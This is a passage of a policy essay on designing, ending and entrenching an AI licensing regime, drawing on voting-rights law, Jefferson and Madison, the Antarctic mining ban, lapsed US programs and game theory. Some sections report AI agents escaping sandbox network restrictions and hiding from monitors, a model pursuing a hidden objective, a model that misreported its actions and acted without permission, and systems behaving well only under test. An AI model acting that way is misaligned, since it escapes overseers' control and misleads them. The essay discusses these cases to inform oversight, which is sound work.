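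Only 17 of more than 12,000 covered places used this route to leave between 1982 and 2009. In 2009 the Supreme Court let cities and districts apply separately, which most could not do before. Nearly 200 places had left by 2013, according to Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent in *Shelby County v. Holder*.

But the law had no comparable procedure for checking whether the formula still covered the right places. In 2006 Congress renewed Section 5 for 25 years, by 390 votes to 33 in the House and 98 to 0 in the Senate. It kept a formula based on data from 1964, 1968 and 1972. To update the formula, members would have had to decide which states to add and which to drop, and the renewal might have lost its near-unanimous support in that argument.

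In *Shelby County*, the Supreme Court struck down the formula by five votes to four because it no longer reflected current conditions. Without a formula, the approval requirement ended almost everywhere at once. This included Shelby County, Alabama, which could not have used the exit route because the federal government had recently objected to voting changes in one of its cities. Ginsburg argued that abandoning the requirement because it had succeeded was like throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you aren't getting wet.

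The Board could copy the exit route by releasing a class of systems from licensing after ten years of good results, while keeping the power to restore the requirement. Parliament would also need to justify the computing threshold with recent evidence at each renewal. Otherwise a court might strike down an outdated threshold, which would release dangerous systems from the regime at the same time as harmless ones.

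### Ten chances to be wrong

Suppose a panel assesses every year whether advanced AI is safe to build, and the Board closes the first time the panel says yes. Suppose also that AI is in fact unsafe throughout, and that the panel has a 5 percent chance of wrongly declaring it safe each year, independent of other years. The Board then has about a 40 percent chance of closing too early within ten years (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and about a 64 percent chance within twenty.

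A wrong finding of "unsafe" lasts only until the next annual assessment, but a wrong finding of "safe" ends the assessments that could correct it. More frequent assessments therefore raise the risk of a premature release. With the same 5 percent error rate, a panel that met every three months for ten years would have 40 chances to make this mistake, and an 87 percent chance of making it at least once. A statute that lets developers reapply as often as they like creates the same risk.

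One remedy is to require two consecutive findings of safety. The chance that the panel errs in both years of a given pair is 0.05², or one in 400. Ten years contain nine such pairs, so after allowing for overlaps, the chance of premature release falls from 40 percent to about 2 percent.

The cost is delay once AI really is safe. The size of the delay depends on how often the panel recognizes safety when it sees it:

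| Chance of recognizing safe AI each year | Average wait for one finding | Average wait for two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |
| 80% | 1.3 years | 2.8 years |
| 50% | 2 years | 6 years |

If the Board costs society $100 billion a year (the invented figure used earlier), the second finding costs about $160 billion with a panel that is right 80 percent of the time. The cost rises to $400 billion with a very cautious panel that recognizes safety only half the time.

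The calculation assumes that errors in different years are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 5 percent chance that the panel's method can't detect the relevant danger at all, and that the panel makes no other errors. If the method has this flaw, the panel would declare AI safe in both years, so requiring two findings would leave the chance of premature release at 5 percent. The second finding should therefore come from different people using a different method. This costs more, but asking the same panel twice may barely reduce the risk.

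### What could certify safe superintelligence

The 5 percent in these examples is an assumption. Nobody knows how often a test would wrongly pass a superintelligent system, because there has never been one to test. Certifiers would have to test weaker systems and argue that the results also apply to superintelligent ones.

In other dangerous industries, companies make such arguments in a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful behaviour). The company calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because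 new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

Some of the evidence could come from testing the certifiers as well as the system. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, and the team without that access failed. Four teams and one model are far too few to estimate the certifiers' error rate, but hundreds of such trials could provide an estimate for systems of that strength and would also show how much access a certifier needs.

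Researchers could also publish predictions of how each new generation of systems will behave before anyone trains it. Correct predictions for several generations in a row, including predictions of new kinds of misbehaviour, would be better evidence of understanding than a good score on a familiar test. They would not prove that the next prediction was right, and a system much more capable than its testers might recognize a test and behave well until it was over. Such a record could justify allowing the next step up in capability, but not certifying that superintelligence in general is safe.

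On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers be required to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Under the proposal, the criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor the system. The company favours measuring capability with perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations.

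The proposal still leaves open two of the four parts of a termination condition. OpenAI does not name a certifier, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal does not settle how anyone would enforce the limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The company's published figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

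Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a more detailed outline the same day. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), it includes mandatory safety thresholds, independent testing and government authority to block models that officials judge unsafe. The outline therefore provides a certifier and a legal effect, but deciding what evidence is needed to pass each threshold remains the hard part.

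### A developer that certifies itself

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent got around the company's internet restrictions during training and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, 2026). The condition for ending the pause was therefore the company's own confidence.

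OpenAI gathered evidence by having teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. The company fixed those flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that agents had no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

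The public learned of this three weeks later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the announcement on 23 October. The day before, two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published a separate review from earlier in the year. They had found an exploit that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

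OpenAI had a competitive reason to resume quickly, and it chose the tests and decided what counted as passing. None of this shows that it resumed too soon, but outsiders could not tell whether the decision was sound in the three weeks before the announcement, and could only partly tell afterwards.

A company's own safety judgment can stop it from releasing a model. Days after the pause began, OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its own test results. According to the company's head of safety systems, quoted in the commentator Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was not always honest about what it had done and would press ahead with tasks without permission. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. The case is encouraging but not a hard test of self-judgment,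 because customers would have noticed these faults and blamed OpenAI for them.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Such a body might stop a single company from setting itself an easy test. But its members would all gain from standards that they could meet and newcomers could not, and would all lose from a standard that none of them could meet. The Board's officials have the opposite interest, since a finding of safety would end their jobs, so neither the standards body nor the Board should have the final say alone.

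### Leaving the test to later deciders

The best argument for leaving termination conditions out of MIRI's draft was that a list written now might name the wrong tests. In a report on this problem for the Center for the Governance of AI, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe distinguishes not knowing which of several futures will happen from not knowing what the possible futures are. A contract can list a separate duty for each known possibility, but not for possibilities nobody has imagined.

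O'Keefe proposes that the parties agree in advance to accept some decisions that other people will make later, when they know more. He says the parties should set standards now to limit those decisions. The law already has tools for this, such as deliberately general standards, duties to renegotiate when circumstances change, and third parties with authority to settle disputes.

For the Board, Parliament could set the purpose now: a developer must be able to stop any system it builds before the system does irreversible harm. It could also decide who appoints the panel, require two findings by different methods, and forbid panel members from owning shares in developers or working for the Board. The panel would choose the tests. Parliament would decide in advance that the licence requirement ends a year after the panel's second finding, so that nobody could demand a new concession at the last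 moment.

O'Keefe accepts that a powerful party may exploit flexibility. A developer or government that had become much stronger by 2045 could press the panel to choose an easy test. A fixed list of tests would be less vulnerable to that pressure, but it could go out of date as FrontierMath did. Courts could provide a partial check. Judges can decide whether the panel followed the required procedure, considered evidence against its conclusion and gave reasons for rejecting that evidence, although they can't determine whether superintelligence is safe.

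## Entrenchment that weakens with time

If a barrier to repeal falls on a fixed schedule, nobody has to judge whether the danger has passed, as somebody must under a termination condition. The Frontier Licensing Board's statute might require a two-thirds vote to abolish the Board during its first ten years and a bare majority after that. The Board would continue after year ten, but parliament could then abolish it as easily as any other body.

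### Jefferson's nineteen years

The best-known argument for laws that expire is in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*. Jefferson held that the earth belongs to the living, who may use it but may not burden the people who come after them. He limited each generation's authority to the time it would take for half of the adults alive on a given day to die. Using a French mortality table, he calculated this as 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. After that, enforcing a law or constitution would be "an act of force and not of right".

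With modern lifespans, the same calculation would probably give more than thirty years. It is a poor guide to how long an AI law should last, because it depends on how long the people who could have consented stay alive, not on how quickly the facts change.

Jefferson anticipated the objection that later generations can repeal laws they dislike. He answered that repealing a law is much harder than letting it expire, because representation is unequal, factions capture legislatures, and every bill meets obstacles. Where three actors each hold a veto, for example, any one of them can block repeal.

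In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied in February 1790 that the same obstacles would stop a legislature from renewing good laws. If property law lapsed every nineteen years, people would fight over what should replace it, and property would lose value as each expiry date approached. He also thought some obligations should pass to later generations. A debt incurred to repel an invasion benefits people not yet born, so it is fair to make them help pay it.

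Defenders of the Board could say the same about restrictions that prevent a catastrophe. But Madison added that the living should not inherit more burden than benefit, and this condition is hard to check when the benefit is the absence of a disaster.

Madison relied instead on tacit assent, the idea that people who don't object to an old law have accepted it. A two-thirds rule weakens that inference, because 60 percent of a parliament might object to the Board and be unable to abolish it. If the threshold required to abolish it later falls to a bare majority, a lack of objection is again evidence of acceptance, and the law never lapses in the way Madison feared.

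### Whether one legislature can bind the next

Courts in the United States generally hold that one legislature cannot bind a later one. In 1879 the Supreme Court considered an Ohio law that had "permanently established" the town of Canfield as a county seat, and held that a later legislature could move the seat. Under that doctrine, a two-thirds clause in an ordinary American statute has no force, and a provision entrenching the Board would have to go into a constitution or a treaty.

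In *Legislative Entrenchment*, Posner and Vermeule (2002) want to discard the doctrine that a legislature may not bind its successors. They describe an entrenching statute as a rule, such as a ban on bicycles in the park, plus a clause saying that only a two-thirds majority can repeal the rule. The clause also covers itself, so that a smaller majority can't repeal it first and then the ban. They think such statutes would be useful. For example, a government could borrow more cheaply if lenders knew that a bare majority couldn't cancel the debt.

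They also compare entrenchment with sunset clauses, which almost everyone accepts. With both, an earlier legislature changes what a later one must do. A sunset clause stops the later legislature from keeping a law by doing nothing, and entrenchment stops it from ending a law by an ordinary vote.

The comparison leaves out a difference that matters to critics of indefinite control. After a sunset, 51 percent of the legislature can pass the law again, but under a two-thirds rule 66 percent can't repeal it. Posner and Vermeule answer that this objection assumes the disputed claim that a majority is entitled to get its way by passing a law. The objection does rest on that assumption, which most people who believe in majority rule share.

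John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport had already made a more legal objection, which Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013) quotes. They argued that a statute that stops a later Congress from acting works like a constitutional amendment, which Congress can't make by statute. Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003) also replied to Posner and Vermeule, in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*. Gilbert (2019), in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*, thought legal scholars had made little progress in reconciling stable law with majority rule.

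An entrenched provision can last for decades even if no court would enforce it. The 1800 acts uniting Britain and Ireland declared their joint established church permanent, and Parliament did not disestablish it in Ireland until 1869. Posner and Vermeule count the acts of union as successful entrenchment because they outlasted many constitutions.

### The bar that ended in 1808

Article V of the US Constitution temporarily entrenched two clauses by barring any amendment before 1808 that affected them. One stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before that year, and the other required Congress to divide direct taxes among the states by population.

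The import clause had its own end date, and Congress banned the trade from 1 January 1808, the first day it could. The tax clause stayed in force after 1808 but could be changed through the ordinary amendment procedure, and in 1913 the Sixteenth Amendment exempted income taxes from it. The tax clause is the closer model for the Board, because it remained in force after its protection from amendment expired.

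The import clause shows the danger of a known end date, because people can exploit a rule before it expires. South Carolina reopened its own slave trade in 1803, and traders brought in roughly 40,000 captive Africans before the federal ban. For about twenty years, the clause had kept any national majority from banning the trade, so an end date is no evidence that a rule deserves protection until then.

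### A rising majority to continue

In 2004 the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed an "emergency constitution" that would make emergency powers harder to renew the longer they lasted. It would cover the powers governments take after a terrorist attack, including detention without the usual evidence. The executive could act alone for one week, or two if the legislature wasn't in session. A majority vote could then continue the powers for two or three months. The next two months would require a 60 percent vote, the two after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent.

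Ackerman expected members to support the powers just after an attack, when opposing them is dangerous, and to feel freer to refuse after voting yes once or twice. A president who knew he would soon need the opposition's votes would also use the powers more carefully. To keep members informed, opposition parties would hold most seats on the oversight committees and see all the documents. After an emergency ended, the majority needed to declare a new one would fall on the same timetable, so a government couldn't let the powers lapse and restart them the next day with 51 percent of the vote.

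The record of emergency powers suggests that a rising majority requirement would restrain a government that faces a strong opposition, but would do very little where one party holds nearly every seat or in the week after an attack. The US House renewed Section 702 in April 2026 with 55 percent of the vote, which would have fallen short of Ackerman's 60 percent step. But 95 percent of deputies supported El Salvador's 57th extension, and France's National Assembly restored warrantless searches in 2016 by a similar margin.

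Two-month intervals would also be too short for the Board, whose tests alone take six months, so its steps might come every three years instead. But Ackerman could accept a renewal failing with 79 percent support because the ordinary criminal law would still apply to terrorists, while the Board's rules might be the only law restraining the developers it oversees.

### The Antarctic mining ban

The *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991) prohibits all mineral activity in Antarctica except scientific research. It took effect on 14 January 1998 and has no end date. Until 2048, changing the ban requires the consent of every Consultative Party, meaning every state with a vote on Antarctic matters. After that, Article 25 lets any one of them call a review conference with different voting rules.

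At the conference, an amendment needs a majority of all parties, including three quarters (20) of the 26 states that were Consultative Parties in 1991. But it takes effect only after three quarters of the current Consultative Parties have ratified it, including all 26 of the 1991 parties. Only Bulgaria, Ukraine and the Czech Republic have become Consultative Parties since 1991, so only they lose their veto under the new rules.

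The more important change lets parties leave. If the conference votes to change the ban and the change hasn't taken effect within three years, any party may give notice and leave the protocol two years later. A state that wants to mine therefore needs enough allies to adopt an amendment, but one government that objects can't keep it in the protocol forever.

The ban also continues unless a binding legal regime is in force to decide whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*, this applies even if the Consultative Parties unanimously agree to lift it. Governments spent much of the 1980s negotiating such a regime, but it never took effect because Australia and France turned against it.

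A law banning superintelligence could copy the requirement by staying in force until a licensing system was ready to replace it. This would prevent a gap between the two, but it would also give states that oppose superintelligence under any conditions a reason to obstruct the licensing system. Morishita accuses anti-whaling countries of obstructing inspection rules in this way.

Many people wrongly believe that the Antarctic protocol expires in 2048, according to *The Antarctic Treaty*, a page published by the conservation coalition ASOC. If the Board's entrenchment weakened in year ten, developers might similarly mistake that date for the end of licensing and plan their training runs around it.

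### Asking the voters

Fourteen American states ask voters at fixed intervals whether to call a convention to rewrite the state constitution. As Ballotpedia's *Michigan Constitutional Convention Question (2026)* explains, the question can go on the ballot automatically, so legislators who like the existing rules can't keep it off. This partly addresses Jefferson's complaint that unrepresentative legislatures obstruct repeal by the people.

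Voters nearly always reject a constitutional convention when the question comes up automatically. Michigan asks every 16 years, and its voters said no in 1978, 1994 and 2010. Central Michigan Life's *Voters reject Proposal 1 for state constitutional convention* (2010) reported a margin of about two to one with 78 percent of precincts counted. The question returned to the ballot on 3 November 2026, and Hartsough and Kochmanski (2026), writing on behalf of the state's League of Women Voters in *This November, say no to Proposal 1*, urged voters to reject it again. Rhode Island's official results for the *2024 General Election* (2024) show that 62.4 percent voted against a convention. Eleven states revised their constitutions between 1948 and 1975, but only Georgia and Rhode Island have done so since, according to the Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *A Brief Michigan Constitutional History*.

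Voters may have refused these conventions even if they disliked some clauses, because a convention can reopen the whole constitution and changing one clause means putting the rest at risk. CBS News' *Michigan Voters Reject Constitutional Convention* reports that opponents in 2010 also called a convention too expensive and said it would slow down a new governor's work. A question about the Board alone, such as whether to keep the two-thirds rule for another ten years, would be a better test of voters' support.

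The counting rule can in effect require a supermajority. Before 1960, Michigan could call a constitutional convention only with yes votes from a majority of everyone who voted in the election, as Ballotpedia's *Michigan Constitutional Convention Question (1926)* explains. If a million people voted and 700,000 of them answered the convention question, it needed just over 500,000 yes votes, or about 71 percent of those who answered.

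### The same support under different rules

Suppose the Board's support in a one-chamber parliament never changes. Its survival then depends on the rule:

| Support for the Board | Repeal always needs two thirds | Two thirds for ten years, then a bare majority | Ackerman's rising majority to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | Survives | Survives | Survives every vote |
| 65% | Survives | Survives | Passes at 60%, ends at 70% |
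| 55% | Survives | Survives | Passes the first vote, ends at 60% |
| 40% | Survives | Opponents can abolish it after year ten | Ends at the first vote |
| 30% | Opponents can abolish it at once | Opponents can abolish it at once | Ends at the first vote |

If 40 percent of members support the Board, a permanent two-thirds rule keeps it in place indefinitely, even though most members want to abolish it. Critics have this case in mind, and a falling threshold fixes it by returning the decision to the majority. If 65 percent support the Board, it is safe under a falling threshold. But under Ackerman's rule, which requires a rising majority to continue, a 35 percent minority ends it at the 70 percent step.

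Temporary entrenchment still provides some protection. Suppose a two-thirds rule cuts the Board's yearly chance of repeal from the 10 percent assumed earlier to 1 percent. If the rule is permanent, the Board has an 82 percent chance of lasting twenty years, compared with 12 percent under an ordinary law. If the rule ends after ten years, the chance is about 32 percent (0.99¹⁰ × 0.9¹⁰).

The threshold could also fall gradually, by one percentage point a year from 67 percent to 50. A Board with 40 percent support would become vulnerable after seven years, when the threshold reached 60 percent, and one with 45 percent support after twelve. Less popular regimes would lose protection sooner, and no single date would matter enough for everyone to organize around it.

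In a country with three veto players, a president could still veto the repeal, so critics there might get more from a sunset clause.

### Who can change the schedule

Both sides have reasons to tamper with the schedule. Supporters may try to extend the entrenchment in year nine, and opponents may try to remove it in year two. States made the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent at the conference convened to decide how long it would last.

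An act of 1694 limited each British parliament to three years. In 1716 Parliament extended the limit to seven years with the Septennial Act, which needed only an ordinary vote and applied to the members who passed it.

A bare majority can rewrite the Board's schedule if it is in an ordinary statute, and if it is in a constitution, the two-thirds majority that created the lock may still have the votes to extend it. The bar in Article V was also weak because it didn't expressly protect itself from amendment. A large enough majority might have repealed the bar before 1808 and then amended the clauses it protected. Nobody tried this, and a court could have ruled that the repeal itself affected those clauses and was therefore barred.

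The limit therefore needs its own protection. A permanent rule against permanent rules looks contradictory, but I think it is much less troubling than a permanent licensing rule, because it only ensures that the majority in year thirty can decide whether the Board should exist.

An absolute ban on extending the lock would go too far, because even 75 percent of parliament couldn't keep the lock if the danger were growing in year ten. A better rule would let parliament renew it for up to ten years at a time, by the same two-thirds vote that created it and only after a general election. A Board whose support had fallen to 40 percent would then lose its lock on schedule, while one with 70 percent could keep it. McGinnis and Rappaport have similarly argued that only a supermajority should be able to impose a supermajority rule.

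The timing of the vote also matters. Albert and Roznai's *Emergency Unamendability* discusses constitutions that forbid amendments during an emergency, and notes that President George W. Bush's approval reached 90 percent after the September 2001 attacks. A government that popular could easily have won a two-thirds vote. The Board's statute could bar any change to the schedule for six months after a serious AI accident, while leaving parliament free to pass temporary safety measures.

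Supporters can get around even a well-protected schedule by moving the rule somewhere else. Levinson and Sachs (2015) question why the law restricts formal entrenchment but not practical equivalents, such as gerrymandering or giving decisions to agencies and international bodies. If a government put the Board's licensing rule into a treaty of unlimited duration, the treaty obligation would remain after the domestic lock expired. The statute could require the lock in any such treaty to end on the same date.

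### Rules that only tighten

Some laws make it easier to strengthen a rule than to weaken it. Under the privacy law that California's voters approved in 2020, a bare majority of legislators can pass amendments that further the law's purpose, but amendments that undermine it need the voters' approval. Under the Paris climate agreement, each country's new target is similarly expected to go beyond its last one.

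Parliament might need only a bare majority to lower the Board's computing threshold but two thirds to raise it. Parliament could then respond quickly if researchers found that smaller systems were dangerous. The two-thirds requirement would also keep a hostile majority that couldn't abolish the Board from raising the threshold instead.

The drawback is that limits set too strictly are hard to undo. Suppose the majorities in five successive parliaments would choose limits of 10²⁶, 10²⁵, 10²⁴, 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations. The limit falls to 10²⁴ in the third parliament and stays there unless two thirds later agree to raise it. Over time, the law settles at the strictest level any majority has wanted, even if that majority was reacting to a false alarm.

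A time limit on each tightening would reduce this problem. A bare majority could lower the threshold immediately, but it would return to its earlier level after two years unless parliament confirmed the change with fresh evidence. The Board could still act fast, but supporters couldn't make a rule permanent with one vote taken in fear.

### Early deals and ways out of them

MacAskill's long reflection would postpone lasting decisions until people know more. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some good agreements are possible only before then. You can insure a house against lightning before a strike but not after one. Similarly, the United States and China might agree to share future resources while neither knows which of them will come out ahead because of AI.

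In Forethought's example, each country has a 50 percent chance of gaining a lead large enough to take almost everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Forethought assumes that each country values every tenfold increase equally, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The gamble is then worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, which is two tenfold increases above 1 and two below 10,000, while an even split would give each country 5,000.

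The opportunity disappears if the odds shift far enough toward one side. If the United States became 95 percent likely to win, it would value the gamble at about 6,300 units and refuse an even split. An AI safety treaty might face the same problem, since a country unsure whether it would win a race has more reason to accept limits than one confident of winning.

Barriers that weaken with time have serious drawbacks, at least in treaties. Forethought suggests expiry dates to make early agreements more modest, but acknowledges two problems. The country that is stronger when the agreement expires will get better terms in the next one. Both countries may also race for a strong position as the date approaches, which could break the first agreement before it ends. Domestic laws have less of this problem, because a party that loses the vote in year ten can reverse the result in year fifteen.

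Forethought also proposes voiding mechanisms, in which the parties agree in advance that the deal is void if an impartial judge, perhaps a future AI system, later finds that it was badly conceived given what they could have known when they signed. This would not release a country merely because the deal had turned out badly for it. Courts already cancel some contracts for duress or mistake, though only in fairly extreme cases. Another safeguard would cap what anyone could commit at, say, 10 percent of their claim on future resources.

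Unlike a falling threshold, a voiding clause releases the parties only if the judge finds a mistake. A sound agreement could stay binding for as long as the parties intended, and a country that had merely grown stronger would have no lawful way out. But this depends on the judge. A country that wanted to leave would argue that there had been a mistake, and a country that gained from the agreement would argue that the other only regretted it. Forethought is more hopeful than not that great powers could enforce such deals, but the enforcement tools it relies on, such as AI systems that hold their own makers to the terms, don't exist yet.

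Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), suggested that parties who trust a wiser future judge to cancel a bad deal could go further, agreeing only on general principles now and letting that judge work out the terms. This would avoid locking in mistaken details, but it would also leave each government less sure of what it had been promised, giving it more reason to keep racing.

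## When a limit ends protection too early

An expiry date can end a protection that almost every legislator wants to keep. On 25 July 2023 the US House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to renew security rules for chemical plants that terrorists might exploit. The rules expired three days later, and Congress has not restored them. A lapse like this removes a safeguard just as a wrong finding of safety would, even though no one has decided that the danger is over.

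### One objection in the Senate

The Department of Homeland Security set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in 2007. By 2023 they covered about 3,200 high-risk sites. Each site had to write a security plan, admit inspectors and check staff against the government's terrorist watchlist.

One day before the program was due to expire, Senator Gary Peters asked the Senate to renew it by unanimous consent, which lets a bill pass at once if nobody objects. According to the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023), Senator Rand Paul offered to allow the renewal if the Senate attached his own bill, which would have scored new legislation for overlap with existing programs. Peters rejected the offer, saying the program should not expire over a "completely unrelated bill", and Paul then objected to the renewal.

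Axios' *Chemical industry scrambles amid lapse of anti-terrorism program* (2023) predicted that Congress would renew the program that September. The program was still lapsed in November 2026, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*.

One senator can block only the quick route to renewal. The majority could have used the ordinary route, which takes several days of Senate time, but in more than three years it hasn't. Dow, BASF and the US Chamber of Commerce all supported renewal, so industry opposition doesn't explain the delay either.

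Paul argued that companies protect their plants anyway, because they have investments to lose and insurers to satisfy. He also said the program duplicated others. *Chemical Security* (2021), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that at least 550 of 3,300 regulated facilities (16 percent) also came under other federal programs, so most sites had no known substitute. Paul had a stronger argument when he complained that his committee had held no hearing on whether the program worked, since an expiry date is supposed to prompt one.

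The lapse didn't produce that evidence, and it made some existing evidence unusable. GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026) reports that the agency in charge had never assessed the effects of ending the program. The auditors tried to use the old inspection records but found them no longer reliable. Even complete records might not have settled the question, because GAO had found in 2018 that the department didn't measure how much its inspections reduced a plant's vulnerability.

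The best figures come from Murray (2023), an official who was urging Congress to renew the program. In *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*, she estimated that in the first four months after the lapse, plants had to decide on access for about 36,000 people whom the government had not vetted. She also thought that vetting would probably have caught a known or suspected terrorist in that time. Before the lapse, inspectors had been making 160 visits a month and finding security gaps on more than a third of them.

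The department's later figures make that last claim plausible but uncertain. Over roughly eight years, it vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the watchlist. At that rate per person, the chance of at least one match in 36,000 checks would have been about 60 percent. At the same rate per month, the chance of at least one match in four months would have been about 40 percent. A match doesn't prove that someone planned an attack.

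Since 2025, the effects of the lapse have been hard to separate from those of staff cuts. GAO found that the agency's active chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 in a year, which also reduced the voluntary services that had partly replaced the rules.

The Frontier Licensing Board's statute could keep accident reports and test records compulsory for some years after the Board closed, so that Parliament would have evidence of the lapse's effects.

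### Four deadlines in fifteen months

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats with the government and each other. Its ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, just as a government shutdown began. Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, let it lapse again for a few days, and then extended it to 30 September. On 2 September, the president signed a stopgap funding law that continued various expiring programs to 11 December (National Law Review, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026), including the cyber law (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026).

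These votes did little to improve the law. The February extension changed only the expiry date, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026).

A longer renewal got caught in unrelated disputes, much as Section 702 did. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Paul, who by then chaired the responsible Senate committee, wanted a free speech provision. The House included an extension through 2035 in its defense bill, but Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate's version in July, citing military action involving Iran and the level of spending, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that the Great American AI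 Act draft also contained an extension.

The first lapse seems to have had a limited effect on actual information sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026), though the article gives no data. Congress later repaired the gap by applying the February renewal retroactively to the original expiry date, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). Retroactive renewal can protect a company from being sued over information it shared during a lapse, but it cannot undo the training of a dangerous AI system.

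### Waiting for the ban to end

In 1994 Congress imposed a ten-year ban on the manufacture and sale to civilians of many semiautomatic "assault weapons" and of new magazines holding more than ten rounds. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to attach a renewal to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The National Rifle Association then turned against the whole bill, and the Senate rejected it 90 to 8. President George W. Bush had said he would sign an extension, but House leaders never held a vote on one, so the ban expired that September.

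Researchers have studied the lapse of the federal assault weapons ban more than the others, but they have not found a clear effect. *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper et al., 2004) found that criminals had used assault weapons in only a small share of gun crimes before the ban, and predicted that renewal would have at best a small effect on gun violence, perhaps too small to measure. Some later studies link the ban to fewer deaths in mass shootings, but RAND's review of gun policy research rates the evidence as inconclusive.

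The political effect is easier to see. By 2022 the industry's trade association estimated that more than 24 million AR-15s and similar rifles were in circulation, so owners and manufacturers had more to lose from a ban than in 2004. The House passed a new ban that year by 217 votes to 213, but the Senate never voted on it. Similarly, if the Board closed for two years, companies that released untested systems in the meantime would have customers who opposed bringing the tests back.

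Companies can also prepare before a limit ends, as Finke expects AI developers to do. In 2004, some gun makers took orders for rifles they would ship after the expiry date. If the Board's tests take six months, no developer would apply for a licence in the last six months of a seven-year licensing law, because the requirement would end before the licence arrived. The law might therefore delay new projects for only six and a half years.

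### The last round

A known end date can also weaken an agreement while it is still in force. Suppose two countries have a treaty against racing to build dangerous AI. In a year when both comply, each gains 3 points. If both race, each gains 1, and if only one races, it gains 5 and the other gets nothing. After each year, each country learns what the other did, and if either raced, both race from then on.

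If the treaty ends after exactly ten years, neither country has a reason to comply in year ten. A country that races gets 5 points instead of 3 if the other complies, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Since both expect a race in year ten whatever happens, complying in year nine can't protect any later cooperation, so they race in year nine as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Each country ends up with 10 points instead of the 30 it would have received from ten years of mutual compliance.

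Now suppose the treaty has no fixed end, and each year there is a 90 percent chance that it continues for another. It still lasts ten years on average. Complying throughout is worth an expected 30 points. Racing at once gains 5 in the first year and 1 in each of the nine further years expected, for a total of 14. Both countries can now do better by complying. If *p* is the chance of continuing, compliance pays when

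3/(1 − *p*) ≥ 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*),

which is true whenever *p* is at least one half.

When people in experiments know which round is the last, they often cooperate for a while and then stop near the end. Pedro Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005) found in laboratory experiments that people cooperated more when games ended at random than when they ended after a known number of rounds, even though the average length was the same. A treaty's expiry date would do the most damage when the parties doubt that they will renew it, because if they all expect renewal, the last year of the term isn't the last round.

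The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran capped the country's uranium enrichment at 3.67 percent and its stockpile at 300 kilograms for 15 years, and some limits on centrifuges were due to ease sooner. President Obama told NPR that by years 13 to 15, the time Iran needed to make enough material for a bomb might shrink almost to zero. President Trump gave the end dates as one reason for leaving the agreement in 2018. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 and was enriching to 60 percent by 2021.

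The enrichment cap failed about a decade before its end date. Iran's expansion of enrichment, which has been measured, resulted from the agreement's collapse, so it doesn't show what happens when a limit expires on schedule. The case is better evidence that end dates can reduce political support for an agreement from the start.

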